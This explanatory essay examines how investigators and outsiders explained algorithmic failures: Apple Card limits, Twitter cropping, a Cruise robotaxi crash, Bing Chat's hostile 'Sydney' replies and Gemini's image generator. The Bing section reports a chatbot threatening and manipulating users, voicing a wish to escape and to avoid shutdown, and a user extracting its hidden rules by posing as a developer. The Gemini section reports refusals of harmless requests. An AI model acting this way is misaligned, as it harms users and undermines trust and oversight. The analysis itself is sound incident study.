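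New York's financial regulator had the data to answer that. New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means using sex deliberately in the decision. The other is disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral produces worse results for women. For the first, the department read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people from the companies and applicants who had complained. For the second, it ran a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. In its simplest form, a regression of this sort fits an equation like

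$$L_i = \alpha + \beta F_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the credit limit of applicant $i$, $F_i$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $X_i$ stands for credit characteristics such as debts and missed payments. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is the part of the credit limit that the other terms don't account for. The key number is $\beta$, the gap in credit limits between men and women with the same credit characteristics.

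The department concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of either kind of discrimination. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions on everyone who had complained to the department, and the bank could do so in every case. In the couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

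The report therefore contradicts, at least for New York, the charge that the card gave women worse terms than men with the same credit record. But it doesn't include the size of the estimated gap or its margin of error, so readers can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed.

The result also leaves open whether women got lower limits on average. If many couples put the mortgage in the husband's name, the wives would have thinner credit files and might get lower limits. $\beta$ could still be zero, because the equation compares women only with men whose files are equally thin. The New York State Department of Financial Services made a related point, writing that lawful credit scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". In an early essay, Myers West, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, had placed the affair in the long history of credit discrimination, and the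 regulator's findings don't conflict with that. The department didn't publish average limits for men and women, so the looser claim that the card tended to give men higher limits is unresolved.

The report doesn't explain the Hanssons' own limits either. They lived in a community-property state, which New York is not, so they were presumably not among the 400,000. Within days, Goldman raised the wives' limits in both publicized cases to match their husbands'. It may have done so because the original limits were hard to defend, or only because the publicity was unpleasant. Goldman's general explanation, that it judged spouses separately, fits the evidence well, but nobody has published the factors that produced a limit of $57.24.

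Hansson had also complained of a "black box", and he was partly right. The bank could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, but customers could not get the same explanation, because the law required reasons only when a lender refused credit and the bank made customers wait six months to appeal a low limit. The department attributed some of these problems to the rush to meet the card's launch date.

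### Twitter's photo cropping, September 2020

Twitter used software to crop large photos for previews. In September 2020 users began posting images of one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person, and reported that the preview showed the lighter-skinned person. Others complained that the software cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their faces.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how users tested this. One pointed out that a single striking example can't establish a systematic preference. Another ran 92 trials with portraits from a standard research collection and found that the software favoured Black faces over white ones. With 92 trials, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even this more careful test could easily have missed a modest preference.

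The three researchers ran their study for Twitter, using the actual cropping model. The model, trained on public datasets of where people look in images, divided a photo into a grid and gave each point a "saliency" score, which predicts how likely people are to look there. The software then placed the crop around the highest-scoring point.

The researchers collected photos of celebrities, with recorded gender and ethnicity, from the public database Wikidata and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing. If the model treated two groups equally, the highest-scoring point would fall in each group's photo about 50% of the time.

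The model favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. When a white woman appeared beside a Black man, it chose the woman 63.5% of the time. This preference was clear but much weaker than the viral examples had suggested, in which the software seemed to pick the white face reliably. The margin of error was one percentage point, but it covers only random variation in how the photos were paired. The smallest group had 213 photos, which the test reused many times, and a different set of photos could have given a different result.

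In a variation on the experiment, the researchers scored each photo separately, without joining the photos, and then compared the scores. The preference for women remained. But the racial preference among men reversed to favour Black men, and the preference for white faces among women shrank. A face's score therefore depended partly on what else was in the image. The researchers suggest that the model responds to contrast, since most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. The user who ran the 92 trials had used plain white backgrounds, which would explain why that test had the opposite result. The researchers call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the unequal results.

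They also argue that the software exaggerated small differences by always choosing the single best point. If two faces in a photo score 0.51 and 0.49, the software always crops to the first and never to the second, even though their scores differ by only 0.02. If it chose at random in proportion to the scores, it would crop to the second face 49% of the time. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical name for picking the highest-scoring option. In a group photo of AI researchers, the top and bottom halves had nearly the same scores, and switching to the second-best point moved the crop from one half to the other.

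A social network can amplify the effect, because everyone who posts the same photo gets the same crop, and a few popular photos reach a huge audience. This mechanism is plausible, but the researchers left measuring the size of the amplification to later work.

The study partly confirms the users' main charge. The software showed a racial preference, but it depended on the image, and the preference for women, which the viral tests had not been about, was larger. The study gives little support to the complaint about women's bodies, and contradicts it for the photos tested. The software cropped away from the head in at most three of the 100 tall photos of each sex, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt, and it did so for men as well as women. The researchers call this part of the analysis preliminary, and the photos, Wikidata portraits of public figures, may not resemble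 those that upset people.

Twitter's researchers released their code, reported the unequal results, and recommended that the company stop this kind of cropping and give users more control, even though a company that studies its own product has reasons to find little wrong. They also argued that even a model that chose each group equally often would take away people's say in how a picture presented them.

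### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

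Cruise's early account emphasised the Nissan's role. On 3 October it showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. The Cruise car stopped for about a twentieth of a second after hitting her. According to documents that Fortune (2024) describes, Cruise's early communication with some regulators mentioned only that the car had stopped after the impact.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and it released both reports in January 2024. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined their timelines. The car moved again because its software misclassified the collision. At the moment of impact, the woman was so close that the car's body partly hid her from the lidar, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car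 was designed to pull over so that it would not block traffic. If the software had recognised a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed where it was. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of Exponent's analysis, an error about the car's own position also contributed.

A camera on the left side had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. As the car dragged her, her body resisted its motion and a wheel began to spin. The software treated the spin as a fault and slowed the car to a stop, still without identifying a person underneath. Without the wheel spin, the car might have gone as far as 100 feet.

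Exponent found no broken hardware and no software malfunction. As in Tempe, the system had largely done what its designers had programmed it to do, in a situation they had not prepared it for. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's emphasis on the other driver has some merit. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan, and Koopman accepts this as "narrowly true". But he objects that a robotaxi has to cope with other people's bad driving, and according to the logs, this one missed several chances to do so. Nearly five seconds before it hit the woman, it predicted that her path and the Nissan's could meet, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit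 her. According to Exponent's analysis, the car could have avoided her completely if it had begun braking at that moment, but it sent the braking command about half a second later. Few human drivers could have reacted fast enough, but Koopman notes that the industry sells its cars partly on superhuman reaction time.

The Nissan explanation is partly confirmed, since it identifies the cause of the first injury and one cause of the second. The claim that the robotaxi simply stopped is contradicted.

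The reports also show what the company knew and when. Contract staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while the dragging continued, and could see and hear what had happened. Cruise's crisis team first classed the crash as minor. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's employees knew of the dragging that night. A message at 3:45 the next morning described it unambiguously, and more than 100 people at the company knew by the time Cruise spoke to regulators and the media. Cruise still left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal regulator that day and on 11 October.

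According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, Quinn Emanuel decided that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video for some officials, but bad internet connections interfered and staff did not describe the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

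Who paid for these reports affects how far they can be trusted. Smith (2024), the law professor who had questioned the police account in Tempe, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. The firm interviewed only employees and contractors, and Cruise released Exponent's report with heavy redactions. Koopman advises reading both reports as the most favourable picture Cruise could present. This makes the damaging facts more believable, because Cruise had no reason to invent them, but it weakens the finding about intent. Luu, who summarised the Quinn Emanuel report in detail, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most of the large ones. If that is right, an ordinary company statement deserves even less trust than its low place in the ranking of evidence suggests.

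### What logs, code and staff revealed

Investigators could see from the logs what the two cars' software had registered, which no video could show. From outside, a car that fails to detect a person looks the same as one that detects her but misclassifies her. This is why capable engineers blamed the lidar in Tempe. Better sensors would have been the wrong remedy, because the car had detected the pedestrian and misclassified her.

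Investigators still get logs from the company, so they need other evidence to check them against. The NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's movements with separate recordings from Volvo's equipment and found that they matched. The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed no such use, and police obtained the streaming history from the companies that provided the video, records that no outside expert could have demanded.

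People with access to the software could test what it would have done under different conditions. Twitter's researchers could score the same faces separately and together, while users who saw only the crops had no scores to compare. Uber could replay the crash with new code. The Apple Card case required a different kind of access, to the files of thousands of other applicants, because the algorithm's treatment of one couple meant little by itself.

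Internal messages mattered most in the Cruise case. Messages that Koopman cites from the Quinn Emanuel report show that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft of the first federal report that did not mention the dragging. They weaken the innocent-sounding explanation for the omission, which was that a paralegal had drafted and filed the report with little oversight.

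But avoiding some of the early mistakes required no special access. Anyone could have found out that American spouses have separate credit files, or tried the cropping tool on a few different backgrounds. Anyone in Tempe could have gone to Mill Avenue at ten at night and seen that the road was brighter than it looked in the video.

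## Bing Chat's hostile replies, February 2023

Outsiders trying to explain Bing Chat's hostile replies had many transcripts but no logs. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat mode that could search the web and write answers from the results. The model came from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* reported the next day that Microsoft would not name the model and said only that it was more advanced than GPT-3.5, the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft gradually admitted people from a waiting list. Within about a week, some of them were posting screenshots of insults, threats and declarations of love from the chatbot.

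### Threats, sadness and love

In *Bing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) collected several of these replies on 15 February. A Reddit user had asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet, because the year was 2022. The user disagreed, fairly politely, and the replies grew more hostile. In one, the chatbot told the user, "You have been wrong, confused, and rude." The last reply came with a button that read "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior".

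Another Reddit user pointed out that the chatbot couldn't recall their previous conversation and asked how that made it feel. Its answer included nine sentences in a row that began "I feel sad because". Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, asked the chatbot what it honestly thought of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. It called him a potential threat and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

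The most famous exchange appeared on the front page of The New York Times. The columnist Kevin Roose discussed psychology with the chatbot and asked about its inner desires. According to Fortune (2023), it replied that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it was in love with him. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the line "You're married, but you love me".

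Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, which soon revealed it to a number of users. Von Hagen, posing as an OpenAI developer, asked for "the full Sydney document" and got a long list of rules, one of which forbade disclosing the name. A chatbot can invent such a list, but Willison noted that other people had extracted nearly the same text by different methods. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who ran Bing, later suggested on Twitter that the leaks weren't the real prompt, because the real one would contain worked examples. But at least part of the text was probably genuine. *Governing AI*, a later Microsoft policy paper, gives "communicate in the user's language of choice" as an example of the company's instructions to Bing, and the leaked rules contain almost the same words.

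### Explanations from the first days

Microsoft explained the problem on the evening of 15 February, the night before Roose's column came out, GeekWire reported. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that replies could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, for two reasons. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it.

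Parakhin gave a more specific explanation on Twitter, describing a "tagging issue" in long conversations that made the model mix up who had said what. If someone was arguing, the model would continue the argument. Users could cause this by writing rude or strange things for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next message instead of its own reply. He also complained that people "just want to break things".

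Willison thought the model had "absorbed far too much schlocky science fiction". He also suspected that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used on ChatGPT. In this kind of post-training, people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The long list of rules made him think Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead. This was a weak clue, because a company can use both. He also pointed to a rule that asked for replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging".

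Gary Marcus, in *Why is Bing so reckless?*, set out the puzzle behind these theories. ChatGPT seldom behaved like this unless people used tricks to get around its safeguards, while Bing went wrong very quickly, and yet the two systems were "basically close siblings". He passed on four possibilities from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton:

- Microsoft had released a new model with no safeguards.
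- It had found ChatGPT's filter too annoying for a search engine.
- It had switched the filter off on purpose, to learn what could go wrong.
- It had expected written instructions to be enough.

Marcus added a fifth explanation, that Microsoft had tried to reuse ChatGPT's RLHF on the newer model and it hadn't worked. He compared this to a DeepMind program that played the video game Breakout well until someone moved the paddle up a few pixels. RLHF changes the numbers inside a model, so engineers can't move it from one model to another. But a company could reuse people's ratings of an older model's answers, and those ratings might be a poor guide to a new model's faults.

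Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows language models closely, proposed the most detailed explanation in mid-February. Gwern thought Bing ran on an early copy of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Gwern reasoned that OpenAI would not have shared its valuable rating data, and that Microsoft, which launched Bing Chat less than three months after ChatGPT came out, had too little time to build an RLHF operation. Microsoft must therefore have trained the model on sample conversations, which is quicker and easier. Gwern believed that live web pages, some of them about Sydney, then further disrupted its behavior.

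### How each cause would work

Because a language model draws each token at random, given the text so far, a whole reply $y$ from Bing was in effect a random draw from a distribution

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, r, h)$$

Microsoft's explanation for Bing Chat's hostile replies is about the conversation up to that point. The science-fiction and missing-RLHF theories are about the model's weights, the worry about web pages is about the retrieved pages, and Willison's remark about entertaining replies is about the system prompt.

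As a chat gets longer, its history $h$ grows while the company's rules $s$ stay the same length, so the rules make up a shrinking share of the text. The history includes the chatbot's own replies, so one hostile reply makes the text read more like a quarrel, and a quarrel is most likely to continue with more hostility. Mirroring works the same way but starts with the user. A rude message makes a rude reply more likely because people on the internet tend to answer rudeness with rudeness.

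The fiction theory depends on what the conversation is about. If someone asks an AI about its memory, secret rules or hidden desires, the exchange resembles the opening of many stories, and the AI in those stories often turns out to be lonely or dangerous.

The missing-RLHF theory depends on a difference between two kinds of training. When a company trains a model to copy sample conversations, most of the samples go well, so the model gets little practice at recovering from a conversation that has gone badly and may revert to patterns it learned from internet text. In RLHF, the model produces its own answers and raters give the bad ones lower scores. Gwern argued this was why ChatGPT tended to recover from a strange exchange while Sydney's errors kept growing.

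Retrieved pages can change a reply even in a short conversation. If a person asks Bing about Bing, the search may return articles and posts about its threats, and the model then continues a text that already describes it as threatening. New screenshots lead to new articles, which could strengthen the effect when later searches return them.

These mechanisms lead to different predictions:

| Proposed cause | Hostile replies in short chats? | Hostile replies to unprovocative users? | Same trouble in ChatGPT? |
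|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | Rarely | Yes, if they chat for long enough | Yes |
| Mirroring or provocation | Yes, if the user starts out hostile | No | Yes |
| Imitation of fiction | Yes, on suitable subjects | Yes, on suitable subjects | Yes |
| Missing RLHF | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Retrieved pages | Yes, if the search finds the wrong material | Yes | No, because it had no live search then |

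Marcus's puzzle is about the last column. People also had long chats with ChatGPT, and many tried hard to provoke it. OpenAI had presumably trained it on much the same internet text, including the same science fiction. None of these factors alone can explain why Bing behaved so much worse. The difference has to come from something the two systems didn't share, such as the newer model, Microsoft's own training and instructions, or the live search. Bing could still have drawn its wording from fiction once something else had removed its restraint.

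### Short chats and polite users

The screenshots are a rough test of the first two columns. Von Hagen's reply began "Hello, this is Bing", and under the leaked rules, the chatbot was to introduce itself that way only at the start of a conversation. The threat was therefore probably in its first reply, in which case a long session can't have caused it.

The same screenshot shows two searches, one for von Hagen's name and one for "Bing Chat". The reply then mentioned his tweets about the leaked rules and accused him of hacking. Without the search, the chatbot would have had no grounds for treating him as an enemy. His question was loaded, because it raised the subject of harming him, but it wasn't rude. Of the early screenshots, this one most clearly supports the theory about retrieved pages.

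The conversation about lost memories was also short. The chatbot wrote its nine sentences of sadness in reply to the user's fourth message. The user had asked how it felt, which fits the fiction theory better than the length theory. Gwern saw the repetition as another clue, because older language models without RLHF often got stuck in such loops and ChatGPT rarely did.

The *Avatar* quarrel fits Microsoft's account somewhat better. The chatbot wrote "You are wasting my time and yours" in reply to the eighth user message that Willison quoted, though he quoted only highlights and the real number may be higher. The user had written "trust me on this one", and the chatbot repeated the phrase in its answer. It echoed the user's stubborn insistence on being right, but the user had written nothing like its accusation of rudeness.

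People post screenshots of odd replies, so these cases can't show how often short chats went wrong. They do contradict Microsoft's suggestion that the chatbot went wrong only after a long session and a lot of prompting. The evidence partly confirms provocation as a cause, since some people set out to break the chatbot and Parakhin described how they did it. But provocation can't fully explain the replies to someone who only wanted to see a film.

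### The trials in India and Indonesia

Parakhin called the hostile replies "a genuine surprise". He wrote that Sydney had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

That explanation wasn't quite right. Fortune found that a user in India had complained on 23 November 2022 about a chatbot called Sydney, whose replies included the words "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft confirmed that this Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. According to Semafor, the company had apparently missed some cases when it analysed the trials.

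ChatGPT came out a week after the complaint, so the rush to compete with it can't explain that exchange. Press coverage of Sydney can't explain it either, since that coverage began in February. A feedback loop through web search may have made some conversations worse, but the chatbot could turn hostile without one.

It is unclear which model the Indian user had been talking to. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the trials had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models". Parakhin said that the first version of Sydney ran on an older model called Turing-Megatron and that the company had gradually improved it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) gives a different account. It summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022.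 Microsoft did so against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. It at first denied having used GPT-4 in those tests, but later confirmed it.

None of these accounts identifies the model behind the November complaint. If it was GPT-4, the complaint fits Gwern's hypothesis well. If it was one of the older models, then a chatbot without GPT-4 also produced hostile replies, and the cause may have been something the versions shared, such as Microsoft's instructions or the sample conversations it trained them on.

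The trials also help explain why Microsoft didn't find the fault before the launch. Parakhin said that most conversations lasted only one to three turns, and that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual kinds of harmful content. Microsoft said its teams began testing GPT-4 for dangerous output in late summer 2022, then ran many rounds of attacks on the Bing application itself. Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible AI engineering, said at the launch that one copy of the model had played a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations. Parakhin later conceded that the simulated users were less creative than real ones and "very nice by default".

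### GPT-4, confirmed, and RLHF, still uncertain

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had already been using it. Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi wrote that people who had tried the new Bing in the previous five weeks had used "an early version of this powerful model", GeekWire reported. This confirms the guess that Bing ran on GPT-4, which Gwern had argued for at length and Stratechery had suggested the day after the new Bing launched. It also explains part of Marcus's puzzle, because Bing and ChatGPT had been running on different models.

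Gwern then declared the whole hypothesis confirmed, including the absence of RLHF. But Mehdi didn't mention RLHF. OpenAI could have made an "early version" before or after applying some RLHF, and Microsoft could have added its own.

The rest of the evidence is indirect. In her talk at the launch, Bird described "fine-tuning" the model with OpenAI's help and using software to detect harmful messages, but she didn't mention RLHF or human ratings. Gwern thought the omission was significant because the talk was so detailed. But many engineers use "fine-tuning" for any additional training, including RLHF, and a launch talk can't be expected to list every training method. The talk does count against Narayanan's first possibility, that the model had no safeguards at all.

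On 1 March, when Bing began offering a choice of conversation styles, Parakhin explained that the styles used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" along with different prompts. So Bing had models with RLHF by then, three weeks after the launch. Gwern took the remark to mean that the RLHF was new, but it could equally describe several models that had all had some RLHF.

The strongest support came in June from a Wall Street Journal report, which Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) and Digital Trends both summarised. According to the report, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished GPT-4 without training it further, and had said that it would take time to reduce the "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, but Microsoft went ahead. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, some of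 whom may have wanted to make OpenAI look prudent. Still, the warning describes what happened in February quite accurately. It makes Microsoft's decision to go ahead one of the causes, and supports the general idea that the model needed more training, though that could mean a first round of RLHF, a longer one, or something else.

In December 2023, however, Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4. Hundreds of workers had prompted the model and picked the better of two answers. Gwern acknowledged the contradiction, but suspected that Duhigg's sources at Microsoft had confused the order of events and were describing training done after the February failure. That is possible, but the theory remains unconfirmed because the one direct report on the subject contradicts it.

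Even if Microsoft did skip RLHF, the omission may not have made the chatbot hostile. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had reported in December 2022 that more RLHF could make a model *more* likely to express a wish to avoid being shut down, which is close to some of what Sydney wrote. Settling the matter would require training the early copy of GPT-4 with and without RLHF and putting both versions through the same conversations. Only OpenAI and perhaps Microsoft could have run that experiment, and neither has published one.

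The missing-RLHF hypothesis is therefore unresolved. It explains the contrast with ChatGPT better than the other theories do, and Gwern was right about the model and apparently right that Microsoft hurried. But outsiders can't easily distinguish it from Marcus's alternative, in which Microsoft applied RLHF and it failed to carry over. The fiction theory is also unresolved, because nobody has trained a comparable model without science fiction in its data to see whether it behaves better.

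### What the turn limits showed

On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. It repeated that very long sessions could confuse the model, and said that clearing the conversation after each session would prevent this. Far fewer screenshots of hostile replies appeared afterwards, which might seem to confirm Microsoft's explanation.

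But a limit on length would have helped under almost any of the explanations. Suppose that length does nothing to the model, and that every turn carries the same 1% risk of setting off a quarrel. The chance that a conversation has gone wrong by turn $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

If each reply had a 1% chance of turning hostile, however long the chat, the chance of at least one hostile reply would be about 5% after 5 turns, 14% after 15 and 40% after 50. Shorter chats would go wrong less often because they contain fewer replies. Resetting the chat also deletes any hostile text before the model can build on it. Microsoft's explanation, however, requires the risk *per turn* to rise as the chat gets longer. The company could have checked this in its logs. It published that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, but not how often replies turned hostile at each length.

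When Microsoft introduced the turn limit, it also banned the chatbot from talking about itself, Popular Science reported in *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. That ban alone would have prevented the exchanges about lost memories and secret names, however long the session.

The results of relaxing the limit are more informative. Microsoft soon allowed 6 turns per session, as Neowin reported, then 10 on 8 March, when Mehdi credited "steady progress" by the engineers, according to Digital Trends. On 13 March the limit reached 15 (Neowin, 2023), the length at which Microsoft had first said the trouble began. By June, Digital Trends considered the chatbot much better than at its launch. If 15 turns had been enough to make any such chatbot hostile, the quarrels should have come back. Their absence suggests that changes to the models and prompts, like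 those Parakhin described on 1 March, accounted for much of the improvement. It is weak evidence about much longer sessions such as Roose's, which Microsoft still didn't allow.

Microsoft's staff presented the limit as a stopgap. Parakhin called it "not the best way—just the fastest". In a later policy paper, the company called the problem "conversational drift" and wrote that it had limited the number of turns "until we could update the system". Because the limit mainly suppressed the symptom, its success adds little to the case for the long-session explanation. That explanation is still partly confirmed, though on the word of a company that had the logs, because Parakhin described a specific mechanism and at least the *Avatar* quarrel grew worse turn by turn as he described. It doesn't account for von Hagen, who seems to have received his threat in the first reply.

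## Google's image generator and search answers, 2024

Outsiders could not tell whether Bing Chat's faults came from the model's training or from the instructions it was given. They had the same difficulty a year later, when Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi uniform. Three months after that, Google's search engine displayed advice to put glue on pizza, and this time anyone could open a link and see where the advice came from.

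### Founding fathers, popes and German soldiers

Google gave Gemini the ability to make pictures of people at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users of X began posting historically inaccurate pictures it had made. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) described one widely shared set of four pictures that Gemini made when asked for a portrait of an American founding father. All four men wore colonial dress, and none was white.

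Gemini also refused to make a "glamour shot" of a white couple, though it would make one of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

The false pictures and the refusals are separate faults that may have had separate causes. It is also unclear how common either was. Before the pause, a reporter at The Washington Post asked Gemini for pictures of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other people without specifying race, and got pictures of white people.

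### Explanations from the first days

Journalists who covered AI suspected *prompt rewriting*, in which software changes a user's request before the image model receives it. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". Casey Newton gave the same explanation in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. He added that image models learn from pictures that reflect the biases of the culture that made them, and companies rewrite prompts to try to compensate.

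Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, suggested to The Washington Post that Google might be adding ethnic terms to requests. Or, she said, it might be generating more pictures than it needed, ranking them by skin tone and showing those of darker-skinned people first.

Others pointed to the company's politics. Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson accused Google of building a pro-diversity bias into its product, and *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics were calling the company "woke". The New York Times opinion column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024) argued that "woke A.I." was "a technical description" of such results. Stratechery first blamed "over-aggressive RLHF" and a fear of bad press.

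A few people asked how Google had prepared for the launch. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the staff probably hadn't had the resources to do the job properly in the time available. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Stratechery, wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". He thought a request for Vikings was such an obvious test that the main question was how Google had approved the release.

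### The words on DALL-E 2's signs

The suspicion of prompt rewriting rested on a precedent from July 2022, when OpenAI announced a technique to make the people in pictures from its image generator, DALL-E 2, more diverse. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a request didn't specify race or gender, but didn't explain how it worked.

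The technologist Andy Baio worked out the same day that hidden software was adding words to the end of users' requests, as Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells*. He typed the unfinished request "a sign that spells" so that the image model would treat any added word as the text of the sign. DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian".

Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). The test was persuasive because image models of the time seldom produced coherent words that weren't in the prompt. Retraining the model on more varied photos might have led it to draw more varied people, but that wouldn't explain the word "black" on a sign. OpenAI then confirmed to the magazine that it added a race and a gender to "underspecified" requests, "with weights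 based on the world's population".

In simplified form, the software picks an extra phrase $a$ with probability $w_a$ and adds it to the request $x$. The user's picture is then a random draw from

$$P(\text{picture} \mid x) = \sum_a w_a \, p_\theta(\text{picture} \mid x + a)$$

The method doesn't change the image model's weights, $\theta$. Its weakness is that the mix of ethnicities, $w_a$, doesn't depend on the request, $x$, so a request for a Viking gets the same mix as a request for a firefighter. If the software made 15% of people white, about half of all sets of four Vikings would contain no white person, and some would contain one or two. This would fit both the viral pictures and the reporter's more ordinary results.

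Mitchell's second mechanism, ranking, fits less well because it can only promote pictures the model has already made. DALL-E 2 originally produced white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO", according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. If Google's model had the same skew and made ten founding fathers per request, the chance that at least four were not white men would be about 1 in 7,000. People who post screenshots can try many times, but Engadget's own test also produced people of color as founding fathers and popes. Ranking alone is therefore an unlikely cause, though Google could have combined it with something else.

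The direct evidence that Gemini rewrote prompts was weak. Ars Technica mentioned a user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the system. Newton asked Gemini why chatbots alter prompts and got a sensible answer, but a chatbot can produce one from its general training data. Nobody seems to have published a test on Gemini as neat as Baio's.

### What Google had "tuned"

Google published its explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), on 23 February, the day after the pause. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He wrote that the model had separately become "way more cautious than we intended" and had refused harmless requests.

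"Tuning" can mean fine-tuning a model, which changes its weights. In casual speech, it can also mean editing the instructions the model receives, adjusting the software that rewrites requests, or changing how strict a filter is. Raghavan did not specify which of these Google had done.

Readers filled in the missing detail with different diagnoses. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) used the words "fine-tuning error" in a heading. McKay, in *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, took Raghavan to mean that Google had fine-tuned Imagen 2, the image model behind Gemini's feature. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, blamed errors in fine-tuning, but then wrote that the underlying models were fine and the problem was in the "software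 guardrails" on top of them.

The most detailed account of the mechanism came from unnamed insiders. In *Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana described a chain of models, based on interviews with people close to the project:

1. The chat model recognises that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model turns it into several more specific requests. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes an Asian mechanic laughing, a Black woman holding a wrench, and so on.
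3. The image model checks these requests against the safety rules, makes the pictures, and checks the results again.

Google had trained the smaller model on examples written by a third language model, which worked from several pages of instructions about diversity. Google used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains only a small number of added weights. If this is right, "prompt rewriting" and "fine-tuning" were both accurate descriptions, because Google had fine-tuned a model that wrote prompts rather than generating images.

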